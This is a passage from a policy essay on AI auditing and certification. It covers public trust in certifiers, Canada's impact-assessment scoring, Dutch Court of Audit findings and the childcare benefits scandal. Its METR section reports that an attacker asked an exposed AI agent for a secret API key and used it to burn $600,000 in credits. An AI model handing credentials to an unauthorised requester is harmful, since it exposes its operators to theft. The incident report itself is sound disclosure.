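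Companies come last in every row. In an online experiment, Blösser and Weihrauch (*A consumer perspective of AI certification*) likewise found that consumers approved most of certification by the government, then by non-profits, then by for-profit firms. Yet most AI auditors and certifiers are private firms. Some of the Swiss respondents who rejected "companies" may have been thinking of developers certifying themselves, but firms that sell certificates can't assume that the public sees them as independent.

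A government certificate would not work equally well everywhere. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, at least half of people in countries including the United States, Japan and Italy lacked confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public's interest. By contrast, between 78% and 88% of people reported at least moderate confidence in universities and healthcare organisations. That question was about developing and using AI, so it is only indirect evidence that people would believe a university's certificate.

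Wischnewski and colleagues' result suggests that trust in the issuer limits a seal's effect. *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures*, an experiment with 180 people, similarly found that the effect of a certificate for hiring software depended heavily on how trustworthy people thought the label was. But people who trust institutions may also be more inclined to trust AI, which could explain part of both findings. De Almeida and colleagues found a clear effect from a label issued by an unnamed foundation with a panel of experts. An unknown certifier can apparently gain credibility by sounding official, which a bad certifier could do as easily as a good one.

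Too many labels could also confuse people. One of Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees complained that organic food had about 20 labels, which shoppers could hardly tell apart. An interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, wanted a central scheme so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". A central scheme would make it easier to learn what a label means, but everyone would rely on the same standard, even if it was poor.

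### People who read audits for everyone else

Most people won't study an audit report, and many couldn't judge one if they did. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 20% of Americans said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate. *Understanding How Information Asymmetries About AI System Capabilities Affect Market Outcomes* (2026) points out that users often can't verify the quality of an AI system even after using it.

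Public confidence may therefore have to depend on people who do read reports and can act on them. A hospital's buyers can refuse the triage tool, an insurer can charge its developer more, a journalist can publish the failures, and a regulator can order repairs. Patients don't need to understand the audit if they have good reason to think someone competent has read it and would have objected if it had revealed serious problems.

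One objection is that patients who couldn't judge the developer now have to trust the hospital, the insurer and the newspaper, which they can't easily judge either. Each also has reasons to be careless. A purchasing department may only want a certificate for its files, and an insurer can accept a dangerous product if the premium is high enough. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many professional investors relied on credit ratings even though they had the skill to question them.

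The objection is right that the trust doesn't disappear, but it can move to people who are better placed to find mistakes and can check one another. Suppose any one careful reader has a 60% chance of missing the flaw in an audit report. If four readers judge the report independently, the chance that they all miss the flaw is 13%. But if one reads it and the other three copy the verdict, the chance is still 60%. The benefit therefore depends on the readers having different interests and reading the report themselves.

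Outsiders have sometimes uncovered things that no single shopper or job applicant could easily have found, as Edelman did by studying website seals and the students did by searching for New York's bias audits.

In both cases, the researchers could get the information without the certifier's or the employer's permission. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) warn that AI developers may be tempted to overstate how well their systems perform or how responsibly they design them, while citing trade secrets, privacy and security to limit outsiders' access. If only the developer and its auditor can read the report, buyers and journalists can do little more than trust the auditor.

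### What a public summary must state

A developer can't always publish a full audit report, since it may contain patient records or details that would help an attacker. The developer can instead publish a summary that lets a buyer or journalist judge how much to trust the audit's conclusion. A hypothetical summary for the triage tool might contain the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 9 of the tool, tested on the records of 2,000 adults at two hospitals |
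| Exclusions | Children, patients who speak through an interpreter, and data security |
| Date | Testing ended on 3 March 2026, and the conclusion does not cover later versions |
| Access | The auditor ran the tests and read the error log, but the developer withheld its training data |
| Failures found | The tool missed 9 of 150 stroke patients. After a repair it missed 2 of the same 150 |
| Conclusion | Reasonable assurance that the tool met the 98% standard for the patients tested |
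| Payment | The developer chose and paid the auditor |

A hospital with many patients who don't speak English would see from the exclusions that it needed another test. A journalist might ask why the developer withheld its training data. A statistician would notice that the second stroke test used the same 150 patients, so the developer could have adjusted the tool to fit those cases. A certificate with only the words "meets the 98% standard" would have hidden all three problems.

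Developers will most want to leave failures out of an audit summary, especially if an injured patient could use them in court. A useful summary gives the number of tests as well as the number of failures, so readers can tell how hard the auditor looked. It also states whether the developer has fixed each fault.

Members of the public want some of the same information. Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees asked who awarded the label, how that body chose its criteria and how the audit worked. They also noticed that the label did not cover accuracy, and some worried that it could encourage "blind trust". Of the 12 interviewees, 11 said the label's definition of "security" matched what they had in mind, but only two said so of "fair user interaction". A summary for the triage tool should therefore replace "fair" with the share of urgent patients the tool missed in each group.

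Readers also learn nothing from a summary about developers that don't have one. As Scharowski and colleagues point out, people can't tell whether an unlabelled product failed its audit or never had one. The certifier could publish a register showing which developers had applied, were waiting, had failed or had lost their certificates. Readers could then distinguish a careful start-up that was still waiting from a company that had failed twice, and a hospital could ask any developer missing from the register why it had never applied.

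## How can governments and civil society groups show that their own AI is well run?

A hospital that distrusts one triage developer can buy from another, but a parent applying for a state benefit has no other benefits office to try, so a badly run system loses no customers. The state may also build the system, write its rules and hear appeals against it. If a ministry says its own system works well, the public has only a first-party check to rely on.

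Public bodies face some scrutiny that companies don't. Courts can overturn their decisions, citizens can request their documents, and many countries have an ombudsman who investigates complaints and an audit office that reports to parliament. But most of the newer tools for scrutinizing government AI start with the agency's own description of its system.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before they start using an automated decision system. The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it, according to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

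| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Other measures to reduce risk | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels, from little impact (up to 25%) to very high impact (above 75%). A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77) gets 15% taken off its risk score.

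Suppose a system for assessing disability grants has 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it in level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and it moves down to level II. The level determines the department's duties. Peer review starts at level II, according to the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. A person must make the final decision only at levels III and IV, so a single mitigation point could determine whether the software may decide grants alone.

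The scoring has two other weaknesses. The measures other than consultation are worth 67 points, so a department can reach 62 without consulting anyone. Also, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question is told to "select the lowest score option". That is cautious for questions about mitigation, but for questions about risk it lets a department lower its score by not finding out the answer.

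The Secretariat's chief information office oversees compliance, and departments must be ready to show it documents on request. Peer reviewers may come from outside government, but no outside body routinely checks the answers. Kaye (2024) reports in *AI Governance on the Ground* that the employment, transport and veterans' departments and the federal police have all used the assessment, and that its designers have revised the scoring several times. Scores from different years may therefore not be comparable.

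The number of missing assessments is hard to know. In 2024 the researcher Joanna Redden listed about 300 federal uses of AI and automation, but departments had published only 18 assessments. Most of the other uses may not have needed one, because the directive covers only systems that make or support decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. But each department decides for itself whether its system is covered, much as New York employers do with hiring software.

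### Britain, Australia and the United States

The UK uses public records instead of a score. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with the public directly. Under the standard, a department describes what a tool is for, how it works, what data it uses, how staff oversee it and what could go wrong. A central government team reviews each record before publishing it, but doesn't test the tool.

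The government made these records compulsory for its main departments in February 2024, through policy rather than law. Only 33 were public by January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. Departments have published more since, but without a full list of tools, nobody can work out what share of them has a record.

Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed on a national framework for AI assurance in June 2024. It applies eight ethical principles through five cornerstones: governance, data governance, a risk-based approach, standards and procurement. Each government decides how to put these into practice, so there is no single rate of compliance to measure. New South Wales, for example, requires its agencies to assess their AI projects and send high-risk ones to a review committee. The federal government requires its agencies to name an official responsible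 for AI and publish a statement about how they use it. A revised federal policy from December 2025 phases in impact assessments.

Australia also has an outside check in its auditor-general, who reported in February 2025 that the tax office's governance of AI was only partly effective. Most of the AI models the office was using lacked a completed ethics assessment, although its own policy called for one.

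An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office sets minimum practices for American federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. The term covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system. Someone who did not build the system must review the impact assessment, but that person can work for the same agency. The agency's chief AI officer can also issue a written waiver for any of the requirements.

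Agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed inventories made under earlier rules and reported in December 2023 that only five of 20 agencies had given complete information. The public could not have told what was missing from the other 15 inventories.

### What the Dutch auditors found

The Netherlands Court of Audit examines the Dutch government's spending and management and reports to parliament. Its board members hold office until retirement, so ministers can't replace them after an unwelcome report. It can examine an agency without being invited, unlike METR, which needed an invitation from OpenAI.

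The Netherlands Court of Audit published a set of criteria for government algorithms in 2021, because the government had none of its own. It then applied them to nine algorithms and reported the results in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The criteria cover governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, with ethical questions spread across all four. An algorithm failed if even one important risk remained high, and six of the nine failed.

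| Who used it | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-testing agency | Helped decide who was medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Fines agency | Matched number plates to addresses for traffic fines | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Flagged welfare payments for councils to check | Passed |
| Enterprise agency | Screened claims for Covid support | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Benefits department | Assessed applications for rent allowance | Failed, mainly on IT management |
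| Social Insurance Bank | Assessed applications for state pensions | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Identity data office | Checked the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several counts |
| Migration directorate | Searched for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed on several counts |
| Police | Predicted where and when crime was likely | Failed on several counts |

A failure did not mean that the algorithm made wrong decisions. The enterprise agency, for example, couldn't show that only the right staff were able to change the software, which is a serious weakness but not proof that anyone misused it. The court also picked algorithms it thought risky, and warns in the full report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), that the results can't be generalised to the whole government. (Algemene Rekenkamer is the court's Dutch name.)

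An agency could easily leave a fault like the one in the passport case out of its own account. The identity office had outsourced its photo-checking software under a contract with no clear agreements about the algorithm. The office could not verify that the software still worked as intended, or that it judged everyone's photographs equally well. A civil servant there who filled in a questionnaire honestly would have had to answer "unknown" to many of the questions.

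The minister responsible for digital policy promised action at once. But the court called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed at odds with what the minister intended. The police had not checked their crime-prediction system for bias or assessed its effects on privacy, and they kept using it for more than three years. According to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, they phased it out from December 2025 after one of their regular evaluations. By then they had also assessed its effects on human rights. The audit may have contributed to either step, but the register doesn't link it to them.

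In May 2026 the court reported on another police algorithm, iTrechter, which searches data from number-plate cameras for patterns that might indicate crime. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* covers 48 risks and finds that the police controlled most of them at least partly. For instance, a public prosecutor has to approve each search profile, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police had again skipped a privacy assessment, this time one the law required. They also didn't record what happened after the system flagged a car, so they couldn't show how often it helped catch anyone.

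Members of parliament then sent the court written questions. Its answers, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), were blunter than the report. The police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which can occur when a profile doesn't mention ethnicity but still selects one group more than others. For about half the profiles examined, they had not explicitly justified the personal data they used. Members of parliament, as capable readers, got more out of the audit than the public could have alone. But the court can only make recommendations, and the police had omitted a privacy assessment in both 2022 and 2026.

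The Netherlands Court of Audit has also examined how reliable agencies' own accounts are. Its *Focus on AI in central government* (October 2024) surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems, 167 of them still experimental. The organisations had not weighed the benefits of more than half of these systems against the risks, and only 5% were in the public register. The court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, pointed out in *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) that an agency has a reason to rate its own system "minimal risk", because it then has fewer requirements to meet. Canada's departments have the same incentive.

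Nine algorithms are a small sample, and a dangerous algorithm can go unexamined for years. The Dutch probation service used software called OxRec in about 44,000 cases a year to help predict who would reoffend, and judges used the resulting reports in sentencing. Justice inspectors reported that OxRec was wrong 20% of the time, according to DutchNews.nl (2026), and the service suspended it in February 2026. The OECD's *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm* (2026) attributes the problem to errors in formulas and data that had affected cases since 2018. An outsider who recalculated a few dozen scores by hand might have caught a faulty formula in the first year.

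### Which check would have caught the childcare benefits scandal?

During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay their childcare benefits, often ruining them. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and years later some parents were still waiting for full compensation.

Software was part of the cause. From April 2013 the benefits department used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should check by hand. The model used nationality as a factor, which the data protection authority later ruled unlawful and discriminatory. The department stopped using the model in July 2020.

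A public record like Britain's might have revealed the problem early if it had listed nationality among the model's inputs. Canada's questionnaire includes a question about how an algorithm uses protected characteristics, but the benefits department would have filled it in itself, and its later privacy assessment of the model did not describe the risks adequately. An accuracy test might not have helped either, since a model can be fairly good at finding errors and still discriminate.

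A bias test on a random sample would probably have revealed the bias. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 applicants are not Dutch citizens, and the model selects 250 people from each group for checking, which is 12.5% of the non-citizens and 3.1% of the citizens. An auditor then has staff check a few hundred randomly chosen applications from each group, and they find mistakes in about 5% of each sample. The model is therefore selecting non-citizens four times as often, even though they make mistakes at about the same rate as citizens.

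The sample has to be random because an auditor who relied on the department's own records would be misled. The Court of Audit gives the example of officials who once pursued cohabitation fraud especially hard. A model trained on their records will be geared towards detecting that offence, and if more women than men commit it, more women will be selected for inspection. Inspectors will then find more violations by women, and the model will appear to be accurate.

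Even a perfect bias test would have missed most of the harm, because the model only chose which parents to check. Officials then demanded the whole year's benefit back over small mistakes, such as a missing signature, because they read the law as requiring it, and for years the courts agreed. To discover this, an auditor would have had to look beyond the software and find out what happened to a sample of the selected parents.

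In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority for stopping the benefits of more than 200 families and recommended compensation. That same year, one of the authority's own lawyers warned managers that it was acting unlawfully. The model still ran for three more years. Nobody who had spotted the problem had the power to make the authority stop, and the ombudsman, much like the Court of Audit, could only investigate and recommend. Better detection alone might therefore have changed little.

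Governments sometimes abandon systems that don't work. Carnegie UK's *Automating Public Services* (2024) identifies 61 cancelled systems in Australia, Canada, Europe and elsewhere. Cancelling a system also has drawbacks, which an auditor ought to consider. Without its risk model, the benefits department needed more staff to check applications, and the officials who chose cases instead could have prejudices of their own.

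### When charities and aid agencies build AI

People who depend on an aid agency may have even less choice than people who depend on a government, and they can't vote the agency's managers out. In 2020 Togo's government and the charity GiveDirectly used machine learning to decide who should receive emergency cash during the pandemic. The software estimated poverty from satellite images and mobile phone records because the country had no register of poor households.

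The researchers who worked on the programme compared its choices with household surveys and published the results in *Nature* in 2022. The software wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer people than paying everyone in selected areas or occupations would have. It wrongly excluded 9% to 35% more than a complete register of households would have, but Togo had no such register. Whether the software looks successful therefore depends on which alternative it is compared with. The study is unusually good evidence of outcomes, though the researchers were assessing a system they had helped to build.

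Few assurance schemes fit such a project. The best-known standard for aid agencies, the Core Humanitarian Standard, sets out commitments to the people they serve, including a safe way to complain. An agency can assess itself against the standard or have an outside body certify it. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard covers how the organisation works, not whether an algorithm finds the poorest families. A charity could also seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but the price may put it off. Elevate Consult's estimates imply four to 11 days of auditors' time for most organisations. At £1,000 a day, an invented but plausible rate, that is £4,000 to £11,000, or 2% to 5.5% of a charity's income if it receives £200,000 a year. Writing the policies and records that the auditors want to see could easily cost more.

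If 20 food banks use the same allocation software, they could share the cost of one thorough test, or a foundation could pay for it. Each food bank would still have to check how its own staff use the software's output. A small charity can do part of this testing cheaply by giving 200 rejected applications to two experienced caseworkers who don't know what the software decided. At ten minutes per application, the review would take each caseworker about a week. If the caseworkers would have helped 30 of those families, the charity has a problem that certifying its policies would not have revealed.

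Donors usually pay for a charity's evaluations and read the reports, while the people who need help may never see them. Someone who relies on a food bank may also be afraid to complain about it, so a low number of complaints is poor evidence that the food bank is well run. Researchers can overlook these people too, as Kim and colleagues did in their trial at the housing agency.

One remedy is a paid panel of recipients, chosen by lot so that the charity can't fill it with people it favors. The panel would need to see how many people the software rejects in each group and be able to delay a change. Another remedy is to let people have a person reconsider any refusal, and to publish how many ask and how many succeed. If half of the appeals succeeded, the software would need work, and if nobody appealed, the charity would have to find out whether people knew they could.

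### METR's own security failures

Organisations that evaluate AI also hold sensitive information and ask for public trust. METR, for example, has access to unreleased models. In a security update on 31 August 2026, it described two incidents from earlier that year (METR, 2026).

In March, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher's app, written largely by AI, was supposed to require a login, but a flaw silently disabled the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for the secret key that gave METR access to a developer's public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in computing credits, which the developer had given METR for free.

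METR says it took so long to notice because its staff were used to heavy usage and strange error messages, its internal dashboard didn't show everyone the blocked requests, and it was using free credits, so there was no large bill to alert it.

In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database of unpublished test results. The database mistakenly included some sensitive material from AI developers' models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw. It believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident.

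METR had a SOC 2 Type I report at the time, which covers only the design of its security controls. Neither incident contradicts such a report, because putting a key on a personal server bypasses the controls and storing sensitive data in the wrong database is a failure of operation. An AI company deciding whether to let METR see its models would learn more from a Type II report, which also covers how the controls operated.

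The update is a better account than most companies give of their failures. METR explains the causes, including some that are embarrassing for an organisation that studies AI agents, and lists its repairs, such as hiring a head of security, adding alerts for unusual spending and separating public systems from internal ones. It also told the affected developer about the theft while responding to it. But METR didn't inform the public until more than three months after the second incident. Before publication, it showed the text to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes at their request. It also hired the security firm that confirmed its findings about the March incident. News reports such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* relied on METR's disclosure, so outsiders have essentially one source.

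If an AI developer had published the same update, METR would have good reason to ask for the logs. The developers that trust METR with their models could ask to see METR's logs, but METR assesses them, and one unhappy with a report could use a security review as an excuse to withdraw access. A neutral body, such as a government's AI security institute or an auditor that METR's donors choose and pay, would be better placed to examine the logs and publish its findings.
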